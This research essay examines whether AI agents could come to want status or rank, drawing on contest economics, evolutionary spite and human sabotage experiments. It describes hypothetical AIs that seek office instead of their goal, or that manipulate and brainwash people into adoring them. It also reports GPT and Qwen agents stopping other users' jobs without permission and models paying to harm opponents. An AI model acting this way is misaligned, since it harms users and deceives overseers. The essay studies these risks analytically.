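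A small error of this kind can do serious harm. To adapt their mathematical example to rank, suppose a cure is worth 20 points to Alice. Each attempt takes about 100 days of preparation, worth 0 points, then one day in a senior post, which she values at −1, and then a day when the cure arrives. The cycle averages about 0.19 points per day. Now suppose an AI's learned reward function wrongly gives 1 point for a day in the post. By that function, the cycle averages about 0.21 points per day, while staying in the post gives 1. So the AI stays in the post and never produces a cure, and Alice's score falls by a point every day.

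Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends can cause this failure if the final goal is hard to reach often and the means is easy to keep. High office is often such a means. Their proof covers only a simple three-state environment, though they expect the problem to be common in more complex ones.

It also matters whose rank the AI learns to value. An assistant that infers from Alice's choices that her promotions are good would seek status for her, not itself. It would want its own status only if it applied what it learned about her position to its own. Some people want status for its own sake, so an AI that understood them perfectly and adopted their goals would want it too.

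### Developers might select agents that outdo others

Zador and LeCun's argument relies on AI having skipped natural selection, but developers can select agents themselves by copying the best and discarding the rest. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Wang and others in which agents' social motives evolved in the game Clean Up. Altruistic motives didn't evolve when selection depended only on each agent's own rewards, but could evolve when group members shared the same fitness. The experiment concerned altruism rather than status, but it shows that the selection rule can determine which social motives spread.

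A desire for rank could spread similarly if it helped agents win. Suppose 10 percent of agents have a built-in reward for rank. The reward makes them persist longer, so they win 60 percent of contests against agents without it. After each round, developers copy each agent in proportion to its wins. The share with the reward rises to 11.8 percent after one round and passes 50 percent after 12, even though nobody chose to build ambitious agents.

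The argument is weakest where it assumes that a built-in reward for high rank helps an agent. An agent that accurately calculates what each contest is worth might do just as well without caring about rank. A built-in reward is most useful when the real result comes too late to learn from, as surviving offspring do for animals. Developers would create such a delay if they chose which agents to copy only after months of work. If they compare agents with each other rather than with a fixed standard, they may also favor spite, since an agent can then gain by making its rivals do worse.

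### Whose approval would count?

To want admiration, an AI would have to recognize others who could admire it. The detectors in Byrnes's account respond to human faces, voices and movements, but an AI might have no body and might meet its companions only as streams of data. Its programmers would then have to decide what it should treat as another individual.

One reader of Byrnes's work suggested that an AI might care only about other AIs and treat human opinions the way people treat the preferences of birds. Hardly anyone cares whether a bird approves of their lunch. Byrnes replied that programmers would have many settings to adjust, so the question can't be answered without a much more detailed design. He is inclined to build detectors specifically for people. If they were too narrow, the AI might be indifferent to people, and if they were too broad, it might waste resources on the welfare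 of teddy bears.

AIs raised in groups would mostly meet other AIs, whose combined approval could outweigh ours even if each human reaction counted for more. In Byrnes's account, arousal multiplies the reward from someone's pleasure. Suppose a pleased reaction counts as 0.5, and arousal is 0.8 for a human and 0.1 for another AI. A pleased human is then worth 0.4 and a pleased AI 0.05. But if the AI pleases 100 other AIs for every human, their approval adds up to 5, so it would gain far more by following the other AIs' norms than ours.

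If neither humans nor AIs set off the detectors, Approval Reward would never fire. This source of a status motive would disappear, along with the sympathy that Byrnes thinks comes from the same circuit.

Making an AI want admiration only from humans wouldn't make that desire safe either. Byrnes warned in 2026 that a superintelligence with this desire might manipulate people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adoration than anyone can now. Among people, the desire for approval encourages cooperation partly because others have similar power and can catch and shame a cheat, but a superintelligence might have nobody to fear.

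Byrnes presents this as one side of an argument with himself. The other side appeals to pride, since someone who cares what a cartoon character would think of them has no reason to brainwash the character. He concludes that such pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's motives developed in the right way. He also worries that an AI could learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across.

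Whether manipulation would satisfy such an AI depends on what its reward detects. A brainwashed admirer doesn't defer freely, so their deference wouldn't be real prestige, but a detector that responds to smiles and warm voices would count it anyway. If the AI sought admiration from other AIs, it would be even easier to run thousands of copies of one that admires it.

### A test for a status motive

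Researchers could test whether agents want rank for its own sake. They would train agents from scratch in groups where higher rank brings more reward and each agent can see its own rank. They would then remove all the benefits of rank and measure how much other reward the agents still give up for it.

The researchers would then stop rank from affecting rewards, safety or how other agents behave. The agents would leave the group soon afterwards so that a reputation couldn't help them later. They should keep learning throughout, and the researchers should rotate them through high and low positions. Otherwise, an agent might give something up for rank only because it hadn't learned that rank no longer helped.

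Next, the agents would choose repeatedly between a higher rank and various numbers of points. The value an agent places on the higher rank is the number of points at which it chooses each option half the time. Brown and Young's maze experiment suggests that artificial agents can have preferences consistent enough for this. They used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score. For about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

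With the numbers from the earlier example, and a built-in reward of 0.2 for agents with an innate drive, the predictions are:

| What the agent has | Price when benefits end | Price after 50 encounters in each position | Will it learn a new way to gain rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a convention | 0 | 0 | No |
| A habit | May repeat old actions at a cost | May still repeat them | No |
| A learned goal that fades | 6 | 0.03 | Only at first |
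| An innate drive for rank | 6.2 | About 0.2 | Yes |

A learned goal that didn't fade would look like an innate drive in this table, and it would also count as a status motive. Researchers could tell the learned goal from an innate drive by checking the reward function.

Testing whether an AI wants status for its own sake requires choices that separate rank from its rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same difficulty with keys and chests. In many layouts, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants only chests. The difference becomes clear mainly when collecting every key requires a long detour.

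Three comparison groups would make the result easier to interpret. Agents that never gained rewards from rank should give up nothing for it, and agents with a known built-in reward for rank should give up about as much as that reward is worth. If they didn't, the test wouldn't be working. A third group could learn that a colored badge unrelated to rank brings the same rewards. If those agents gave up just as much for the badge after it became worthless, the cause would be a general tendency to hold on to old goals, not something specific to status.

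The researchers could also vary who sees an agent's rank. An agent that gave up as much for a secret rank as for a public one would seem to want the position itself, while one that gave something up only when others could see its rank would seem to want their admiration. To find out whose admiration it wanted, the researchers could show the rank to humans in some trials and to other AIs in others.

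## Is competition for rank bound to be zero-sum?

A competition is zero-sum if the gains and losses always cancel out, and a ranking is zero-sum by definition. A group of ten has ten places however hard its members try, and only one agent can hold the top rank. When another agent takes it, the previous holder drops to second.

Even when only one agent can win a rank, the effort that agents put into competing for it can help or harm everyone. Two chemists who both want to be the best in their field may work late on a vaccine. Only one of them gets the reputation, but everyone benefits from the vaccine. When two spammers compete to send the most email, their extra work leaves everyone with more spam.

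### A contest in which effort buys a chance of winning

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such competitions. Each contestant decides how much to spend and doesn't get it back, even if it wins. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so an agent that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a three in four chance of winning.

Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth 100. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect:

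expected payoff = 100 × x / (x + y) − x

If the rival spends 25, an agent that also spends 25 expects 50 − 25 = 25. It would expect 24.4 if it spent 20, and 24.5 if it spent 30. Each agent therefore does best by spending 25 when the other does, and Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010) show in *A generalized Tullock contest* that the game has no other stable outcome.

Together, the agents have spent effort worth 50 to decide who gets a prize worth 100. If that effort benefits nobody else, they have wasted the equivalent of half the prize and would have done better to toss a coin.

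Now suppose that each unit an agent spends also gives the other agent 2. Each agent then receives an extra 50, so it ends up with 75 and the total rises to 150. The agents still spend 25 each, because neither can affect what it receives from the other. The general rule is:

total value = prize + (benefit to others per unit spent − 1) × total spending

Competition adds value when each unit of effort gives others more than the 1 unit of value it uses up. If each unit of effort instead takes 1 unit of value from others, the total value falls to zero.

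The same reasoning applies when the prize is only rank, so a group can gain from a competition for something that is strictly zero-sum. Suppose the higher place is worth 50 to its holder and the lower place −50. The gap between winning and losing is still 100, so each agent still spends 25. The values of the two places cancel out, so the group's total is −50 if the effort helps nobody and +50 if each unit of effort gives others a benefit of 2.

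With more contestants, each one spends less but the group spends more. In a contest among n agents, each spends the prize times (n − 1)/n², as Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, sets out. For a prize of 100:

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Total value if effort helps nobody | Total value if each unit gives others 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
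| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 190 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 199 |

A large population magnifies whatever side effects the effort has. A hundred agents competing in a useless way burn almost the entire prize.

Effort also depends on who benefits from it. If only the loser benefits, gaining 1 for each unit of the winner's effort, each agent puts in 20 units rather than 25, because losing is less bad. If only the winner benefits from the other's effort, each puts in about 33. Chowdhury and Sheremeta compare the first case to research in countries that don't protect property rights, where firms would rather copy than invent. So letting the loser share the benefits can weaken the competition that produces them.

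Agents can often choose what kind of effort to make. *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) models people who can gain status either by producing wealth or by fighting over wealth that already exists. When status becomes more important, their response depends on how many contestants there are, how secure property is, and how much productive work they give up by fighting.

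Some economists are fairly optimistic that competition for status can direct people's efforts toward useful work. The survey *Social status and economic performance* (1998) discusses the view that societies use status to reward activities that markets reward badly, such as basic research. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) predicts that markets tend to split the worst contests into competing hierarchies and to turn damaging contests for status into more useful ones for prestige. Someone who ranks low in the office can then rank high in a choir. But this only works if people can choose their hierarchy, and agents in a training group usually can't.

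### When does harming a rival pay?

The agents in Tullock's contest want the prize and don't care how their rivals do. Suppose instead that an agent judges its results by comparison, as people in the fishing game may have done, and subtracts the average of the others' payoffs from its own. It can pay 1 to cost one rival 3. In a group of N agents, its gain is:

gain = 3 / (N − 1) − 1

If an agent is measured against the average score of the others, whether it gains by giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 depends on the number of agents. With two agents, the rival's loss counts in full, so the agent's relative score rises by 2. With four, the others' average falls by 1, which only offsets the agent's own loss. With 101, the average falls by just 0.03, so the agent ends up 0.97 worse off. In general, harming a rival improves an agent's relative score when the rival's loss, divided by the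 number of other agents, is greater than the agent's own loss.

An agent that cares less about how it compares with others may not sabotage them at all. If it subtracted only a quarter of the others' average, sabotage would leave it worse off by 0.25 when it had a single rival (0.75 − 1 = −0.25).

A large group doesn't always protect against harm, because an agent may compare itself with only a few members of the group. If an agent competes with two of its hundred colleagues for a post and ignores the rest, its gain from harming one of the two is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Employees sometimes sabotage one another when they compete for a single promotion. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reports that many people compete more with members of their own group than with outsiders. This tendency was unrelated to how much more generous and trusting they were towards their own group, so friendly relations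 within a team don't rule it out.

Harm that reaches all rivals at once isn't diluted by their number either. If an agent gives up 1 point to lower the score of each of 100 rivals by 3, their average falls by 3 and the agent gains 2 relative to it. Software agents may be able to do this with little effort, for example by corrupting a file that all their rivals rely on.

Comparison also changes how hard agents compete. In the contest for 100, two agents that each want to finish ahead of the other spend 50 apiece, which together equals the whole prize. If one cut its spending to 25, its expected payoff would rise from 0 to 8.3. But its rival's would rise to 16.7, so by its own standard it would be worse off. Leininger shows that any number of agents who try to beat the average of the others will together spend as much as the prize is worth.

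The difference between the two kinds of agent depends on what their effort does to the rival:

| Effect of each unit spent on the rival | Agents that want the prize | Agents that want to be ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 2 | Spend 25 each; total value 150 | Spend 16.7 each; total value 133 |
| None | Spend 25 each; total value 50 | Spend 50 each; total value 0 |
| Costs 0.5 | Spend 25 each; total value 25 | Spend 100 each; total value −200 |

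An agent that wants to be ahead does less useful work, because it counts any help to its rival as a loss, and more harmful work, because it counts harm to the rival as a gain. In the first row, the agents still compete usefully, but their useful effort falls to two-thirds of its original level once both want to be ahead.

A status motive doesn't always involve this kind of comparison. Byrnes's Approval Reward alone wouldn't put an agent in the right-hand column, but the desire for superiority that Anderson and Hildreth describe would.

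### Selection in small populations

Selection can favor harmful behavior even when no agent starts out caring how others do. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended Maynard Smith's idea of a stable strategy to finite populations. In a small population, an animal that gives up some of its own fitness to harm a rival can still gain an advantage, because the harm noticeably lowers the average fitness it has to beat. In a very large population, the same harm barely changes the average, so the animal falls behind.

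Schaffer asked whether a single individual that breaks with the common strategy does better than those who keep to it. Its strategy will spread if it loses 1 point while each of the others loses 2, but not if it gains 1 while each of them gains 2. A stable strategy therefore has to keep competitors' payoffs down as well as raise its user's own. Schaffer called this behavior "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks.

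In a small population, selection thus produces agents that behave as if they wanted to be ahead. In the contest for a prize of 100, agents in a population of two evolve to spend 50 each rather than 25. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, found that such populations can even spend more than the prize is worth. This happens when spending has increasing returns, meaning that doubling it more than doubles an agent's odds of winning.

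Agents also spend less on competing when they compete against only some of the agents they are compared with. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, distinguishes the n agents in each contest from the N agents in the population. Selection gives beating one's direct rivals a weight of (n − 1)/(N − 1). If agents compete in pairs for a prize of 100, each spends 50 in a population of 2, about 33 in a population of 4 and 25.3 in a population of 100.

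Whether a large population prevents spite depends on how the developer chooses which agents to copy. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) shows that spite can evolve when selection depends on local outcomes rather than on the whole population. If the developer pairs off 100 agents and keeps the winner of each pair, every agent has to beat only one rival, just as it would in a population of two.

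Individuals can also harm others by withholding help. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, discusses a model by Patrick Forber and Rory Smead in which individuals meet in pairs and either help each other or withhold help at a small loss to themselves. In a population of 100 with a loss of 0.1, selection favors withholding once the help is worth more than 9.9 to the would-be recipient. This is the same condition as before, because 9.9 divided by 99 others is 0.1. The paradox is that selection favors withholding help more strongly when the help is more valuable.

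Heydon shows that the problem shrinks if two individuals who both withhold help incur an extra penalty when they meet. The penalty makes it harder for withholding to take over, but it can't stop the first individual to withhold help, which has no others like itself to meet.

Biologists disagree about whether to call any of this spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (2020) that harming others at random in a small population is selfish. The animal is worse off at first, but its offspring then face less competition, so more of them survive. On their definition, a spiteful animal ends up with fewer surviving offspring, and selection can favor spite only if the animal directs the harm at individuals less related to it than the rest.

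Their argument concerns what the behavior achieves, not what motivates it. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite from psychological spite for a similar reason. Animals don't have sex in order to leave descendants, and an animal may harm its rivals simply because it likes to, with no idea that its offspring will benefit.

### How an AI could become spiteful

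*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) discusses how an AI could acquire such a liking. It is an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. The essay defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This covers a general wish to harm, a desire for revenge and hostility towards a particular group. The essay suggests four ways training could produce spite.

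Spite could make threats believable. In Rachum's version of Chicken, an ordinary agent yields to a committed hawk, losing 2 points instead of 10 while the hawk gains 5. A spiteful agent subtracts its opponent's points from its own, so yielding is worth −2 − 5 = −7 to it and fighting is worth −10 + 10 = 0. It therefore prefers to fight. If an ordinary opponent knows this, it will yield, and the spiteful agent will get 5 points. Training that rewards only points could therefore favor an agent that also values its opponent's losses. This works only if opponents can recognize the spiteful agent, and two such agents would each lose 10 points every time they met.

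This can be called spite, even though the harm brings a benefit, because the agent fights out of a desire to see its opponent lose. The benefit explains why training selects the agent. If the agent fought only to gain points, it would back down as soon as an opponent refused to yield to its threat.

An AI could also learn to value harming others because doing so is associated with high scores. If developers keep only the highest-scoring agent in each group, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the other agents' scores. Zero-sum games create the same pressure. Developers can reduce this pressure by scoring each agent against a fixed standard.

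A third source is human behavior. People often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, and an AI trained to imitate them, or to infer what they want, could pick up the same tendency. Macé and colleagues note that few people have a general desire to do others serious harm, but the desire to punish wrongdoers is very common. An AI that learned from people would therefore be more likely to become vengeful than cruel to everyone.

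Finally, a reasonable tendency could generalize badly. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. No agent betrays another during training, so none carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness. The first betrayal, perhaps an accidental one, could set off a punishment that no developer has seen.

Most of the evidence since 2023 concerns language models, which could have learned such behavior from people. In an example from *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B cooperated in a game at first, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models watched one player divide 30 points with another. They could then give up as many as 9 of their 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The paper concludes that the models put emotion ahead of the points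 they would lose when they enforced fairness.

These results show that language models sometimes accept a loss to harm others, but not that they want to harm them. Qwen may have been trying to discourage another aggressive move, and many people would punish an unfair player in the second game. The evidence of spite would be better if a model accepted a loss to harm an opponent who had done nothing wrong, in a final round with nobody watching. Even then, the model could be imitating a spiteful character from fiction.

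For brain-inspired AIs raised in groups, the greater danger is probably training itself. They would meet the same rivals repeatedly, as agents do in Chicken, and their developers might well keep whichever did best. A designer could also take a fifth route that isn't on Macé's list, by copying the friend-or-enemy setting from Byrnes's theory, which would build spite in from the start.

### Why spite makes costly conflict more likely

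Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. If they fight, they destroy 40, and each has an even chance of taking the rest, so each can expect 30. If both care only about their own share, each will accept any deal that gives it more than 30, so they can agree on any split between 30–70 and 70–30.

Now suppose each agent subtracts half the other's payoff from its own. Fighting is then worth 30 − 15 = 15. An offer of 40 leaves 60 for the other side and is worth only 40 − 30 = 10, so the agent would rather fight, even though it expects to get less. It accepts only offers above about 43. The range of possible deals shrinks from 40 points wide to about 13.

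The narrower range matters because AIs may not know what others will accept. If an AI overestimates its strength and demands 60, an ordinary opponent will accept but a spiteful one will go to war. Macé and colleagues give the same two reasons in general terms. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less because its opponent suffers too, and it enjoys winning more because its opponent is left with less. They add that spite could stop AIs that share human values from forming alliances against those that don't.

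They also name excessive concern for honor or status as another preference that could make conflict more likely. An agent that wants dominance might reject a split because accepting it would look like submission, even if the split is better than fighting. If conceding meant a loss of rank that it valued at 15 points, it would turn down an offer of 40, just as the spiteful agent does, but without wishing its opponent any harm.

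Macé and colleagues focus on spite partly because preferences may last longer than other features of an AI, since agents generally try to preserve what they value. If developers failed to give an AI the right goals, they might at least have made it less eager to fight. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that this can work. They also see a risk that other agents would offer worse deals to an AI that seemed less spiteful, but they expect this effect to be small because those agents may not know how spiteful the AI is.

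The argument is mostly theoretical, and nobody has observed two AIs fight a damaging war out of spite. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk still describes reducing conflict between powerful AI systems as its main line of research.

### Groups of agents can do badly without wanting status

AIs that waste resources or interfere with one another's work could be competing for rank, but there are simpler explanations. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five frontier language models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource and the agents had no ranks to compete for. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served all the users. In others, each user had their own agent.

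In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the highest possible value. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64 percent. Teams scored 30 percent when their agents could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't.

Many of the agents did too little rather than fighting too hard. In teams of four Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. No agent seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

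Other agents did behave aggressively. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, according to a language model that judged consent, whose judgments the researchers had not checked against human ones. These takeovers had a practical use, though they might look like a struggle for dominance. Each agent had its own user's jobs to finish, and stopping someone else's freed up part of the budget. Runs with takeovers also usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them.

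The most successful remedies addressed information and responsibility, and left the agents' motives alone:

- **The shared budget:** The researchers added a team leader with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Giving one agent authority therefore helped the group, although no agent had competed for the position.
- **A fully booked clinic:** Agents had to find urgent appointments for patients by moving routine ones. Clearer instructions about when to book raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.
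- **Group orders and bookings:** One user in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order almost always had a message about the request waiting, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before the message reached it. The researchers then reran failed runs and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 teams now honored the request in 73 percent of these runs, compared with 46 percent when nothing changed.

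A desire for rank can't easily explain why a message went unread. The researchers didn't test for such a desire, so the experiments don't rule it out, but they show that a group's poor results are weak evidence of it.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably solve these problems either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied agents that each had to decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it. Medical devices that share one wireless channel on a hospital ward face this problem. More sophisticated agents did better or worse as a group depending on the capacity per agent.

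Agents can also take too little. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups left a resource underused even when every member had evidence that there was more of it. Rivalry probably didn't cause this, since agents trying to get more than each other should have rushed to take the extra.

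## What has competition for status done to human groups?

Telling people how they rank can make them work harder, even when rank brings no money. Giving them a way to hurt their rivals can undo most of the benefit. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, found both effects in an experiment with 585 students in France.

The students worked in groups of three that changed every round. They had two minutes to decode numbers into letters, a deliberately dull task, and earned 1 euro per round however much they decoded. They could also read magazines in their cubicles instead. Some students saw only their own score, while others also saw their rank. Some of those who saw their rank could then pay 5 cents a point to raise their own score or, in a separate condition, to lower someone else's.

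| | Correct answers per round | Score after any changes |
|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Ranks shown | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Ranks shown, can raise own score | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Ranks shown, can lower others' scores | 25.5 | 25.1 |

Seeing ranks raised students' output by 25 percent, but the option of sabotage wiped out about two-thirds of that gain. Sabotage itself took only 0.4 points off the average score. Most of the loss came from students solving fewer problems. They did no work in 8.2 percent of cases when sabotage was possible, compared with 0.6 percent when they only saw ranks. Buying points for oneself, another kind of cheating, barely reduced output.

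Students gave up money for a rank that brought them none, which is fairly good evidence of a status motive. But the amounts were small, and some students may have sabotaged others just because they were bored.

### When colleagues judge each other's work

Many workplaces award money or promotions by rank. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) found in *Tournaments and Office Politics* that such a contest increased effort only when workers couldn't sabotage one another.

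In 20 sessions, groups of eight students spent half an hour printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Everyone earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions, the most productive student also won $25. The students then counted and rated one another's envelopes. A supervisor's assessment always affected pay, and in half the sessions, some with the bonus and some without, the students' assessments of one another did too. A postal worker with no stake in the result later checked everything.

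The postal worker credited students with an average of 11.1 good envelopes each without the bonus and 12.3 with it. When the bonus also depended on rivals' assessments, the postal worker credited them with only 9.6, and their rivals credited them with 7.6. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing.

Fear of unfair treatment seems to have reduced effort. Only 60 percent of the students in this version of the contest expected others to report their output correctly, compared with nearly everyone in the other versions. Once Carpenter and colleagues took these expectations into account, the fall in output disappeared. But they asked about expectations after the students had finished working, so those who had done little may have been making excuses.

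Students competing for a bonus undervalued their rivals' work by almost one envelope when their assessments didn't affect anyone's pay, and by two envelopes when they did. Carpenter and colleagues therefore attribute about 47 percent of the sabotage to emotion and the rest to strategy. This split is very rough, because it assumes that the two effects add together, and the smaller effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

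Even the honest contest was an expensive way to get more work done. For a group of eight, it added about 9.4 envelopes and $34.37 in pay, or $3.67 per extra envelope, compared with the ordinary rate of $1.

The laboratory study *Sabotage in Tournaments* found that people worked harder, but also sabotaged their rivals more, when the gap between the winner's and loser's pay was wider. They sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage".

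Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study of soccer by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in which a stronger incentive to win led teams to put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, but the number of goals didn't change. Carpenter and colleagues also cite a survey of Australian manufacturing by Drago and Garvey, in which workers helped one another less when more depended on promotion. Refusing to help is harder to detect than sabotage and probably much more common.

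### Paying to make someone else poorer

Some experiments remove the contest and only let people destroy someone else's money. In a 2001 game by Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald, most participants gave up some of their own money to do this, according to Charness and colleagues. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh later studied pairs of players who could simultaneously destroy each other's money, with no conventional reason to do so. Up to 40 percent did, particularly when they could hide it.

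Envy of richer people can't fully explain this. In a 2011 experiment, people were also especially likely to destroy money when everyone had the same amount. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, someone who pays to get ahead of an equal has a negative b, meaning they enjoy being ahead.

There are other explanations. When both players choose at once, one may destroy the other's money because she expects the other to destroy hers. People may also press the only button on the screen because they assume the experimenter wants them to. These games are good evidence that many people will harm a stranger at a small cost to themselves, but weaker evidence that they do so for status. The importance of secrecy suggests that concern for reputation normally restrains them.

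### Leaders who hold back their best people

People who already have rank can harm their group by defending that rank. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) reviews experiments in which some participants led a small group and decided how to divide its rewards. Some leaders had a secure position, while others could lose theirs during the session. Other participants belonged to groups of equals. The researchers told participants that one member of their group was especially good at the task.

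A questionnaire measured how much each participant wanted authority and how much they wanted respect. Leaders who strongly wanted authority tended to protect their position when they could lose it:

- **Roles:** They made the skilled member the timekeeper for a puzzle, rather than the director or builder. In another experiment, they gave a difficult math task to a student who was majoring in English literature and creative writing.
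- **Membership:** When the group had one person too many, they sent the skilled member away and kept an inept one.
- **Information:** They kept most of the best clues to themselves.
- **Alliances:** They limited the skilled member's messages to others, or chose a partner for that person who was likely to be incompatible.

They also placed their own chair about 5 inches from the skilled member's, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals. Those who felt more threatened sat closer, which suggests they wanted to keep an eye on a rival.

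These leaders stopped undermining the skilled member when their position was secure. They also stopped when they faced a rival group, in the experiments that introduced one. Not all insecure leaders behaved badly. Maner and Mead report in *The essential tension between leadership and power* that leaders served the group's goals in most cases.

People who wanted higher rank could be just as disruptive. When a group had no leader yet but someone could become one, participants with a strong desire for authority preferred an unstable hierarchy, even though the researchers said a stable one would work better. They also disrupted communication and spread negative gossip.

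Leaders who wanted respect shared their clues freely and gave the skilled member an influential role, even when this put their own position at risk. This fits Henrich and Gil-White's theory that experts gain prestige by being worth learning from. But the desire for respect also has drawbacks. When subordinates could see their decisions, these leaders abandoned their first choice and went along with the group's opinion, though in private they kept to their own judgment. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams* (2015), Maner said his team's flattering picture of such leaders was "probably an oversimplification".

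The desires for authority and respect correlated between 0.30 and 0.65 in the experiments, so people who wanted one tended to want the other, and they don't divide neatly into two types. The results describe what happens as one desire increases while the other stays the same. The questionnaire measured "dominance" with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going", which a conscientious project manager might agree with without wanting to frighten anyone.

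### Rivals, awards and public rankings

The best-known evidence that rivalry is productive comes from amateur runners. Gavin Kilduff of New York University studied 82 members of a running club over 112 races. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Rivalry*, they ran about 4.92 seconds per kilometer faster when a rival was in the race, an improvement of about 1.6 percent for someone who takes five minutes per kilometer.

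Kilduff identified the runners' likely rivals by similarity in age and gender, how often two people had raced each other, and how closely matched they were, not by having the runners name them. Runners may therefore have been faster for reasons other than rivalry. For example, two well-matched runners might both enter the races for which they have trained hardest. Science News' *To do your best, find a rival* quotes a psychologist who says, more generally, that the link isn't quite proof that rivals cause the improvement.

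Kilduff also asked 317 people to recall a past competition. Those asked about a rival reported more motivation and a bigger boost to their performance than those asked about an opponent who wasn't a rival. This evidence is weak, since people may remember their rivals because those contests were exciting. College basketball teams defend harder against rivals, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Gavin Kilduff's research on the impact of rivalry is highlighted*. Kilduff warns in Medical Xpress (2014) that people may take more risks or act less ethically to outdo a rival.

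Awards can increase effort even when they have no cash value. Michael Kosfeld and Susanne Neckermann (2011) found that the chance to win a symbolic award raised the performance of students hired for data entry by about 12 percent. But when Charness and colleagues gave the top student in each group a picture of a gold medal and the bottom one a donkey hat, the symbols slightly reduced effort. The researchers had expected this because the symbols brought no recognition from anyone in charge. The donkey hat might also have discouraged people, but the experiment didn't test it separately from the medal.

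Rankings don't always help. In Iwan Barankay's three-year trial with furniture salespeople, sales rose by about 11 percent when the salespeople stopped receiving feedback on their rank. Charness and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning that they ranked lower than they had expected. The trial was randomized and involved real employees, so it deserves considerable weight against laboratory sessions of an hour or two. A ranking may motivate people at first and discourage them once they learn that they will probably never reach the top.

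### Spending to keep up with others

Households also compete through what they buy. The economist Robert Frank compares much of this spending to an arms race. Suppose good schools are in expensive neighborhoods, and every family works longer hours to afford a house near a better school. House prices rise, but half the children still attend schools in the bottom half. The families have less free time and rank in the same order as before.

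Frank's argument requires people to care more about relative position in some areas than in others. If they compared their free time as keenly as their houses, they would have no reason to sacrifice one for the other. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, 257 people at Harvard's school of public health chose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the lower income, which put them ahead of others. People cared much less about having more vacation than others.

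People gave up nothing by answering this way, and probably few would actually take a 50 percent pay cut just to be richer than their neighbors. Some may also have doubted that prices would stay the same if everyone else were so much richer.

Better evidence comes from a Dutch lottery that gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postcode. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that people without tickets who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other people without tickets. Because the postcodes were chosen at random, differences in taste or income are unlikely to explain this. The neighbors may have envied the winners, or the new car next door may simply have reminded them that theirs was old.

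### Students, short games and failed replications

Most of these experiments used students who met for an hour or two. In a real office, a saboteur might face retaliation for years, which could discourage sabotage or turn it into a feud. Reputations also take time to form. In Redhead's study of student groups, dominance stopped bringing status within weeks, so single-session experiments may overstate how well dominance works.

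The experiments on leaders warrant particular caution. In their review, Maner and Case mostly report the direction of the effects on leaders' behavior and rarely their size. The main finding also depends on a combination of personality and situation, and reliably measuring the effect of such a combination usually takes many more participants than measuring a simple difference between two groups. The review comes from the laboratory that ran the experiments. The pattern appeared across many different tasks, which is reassuring, but independent replications with large samples would be more reassuring.

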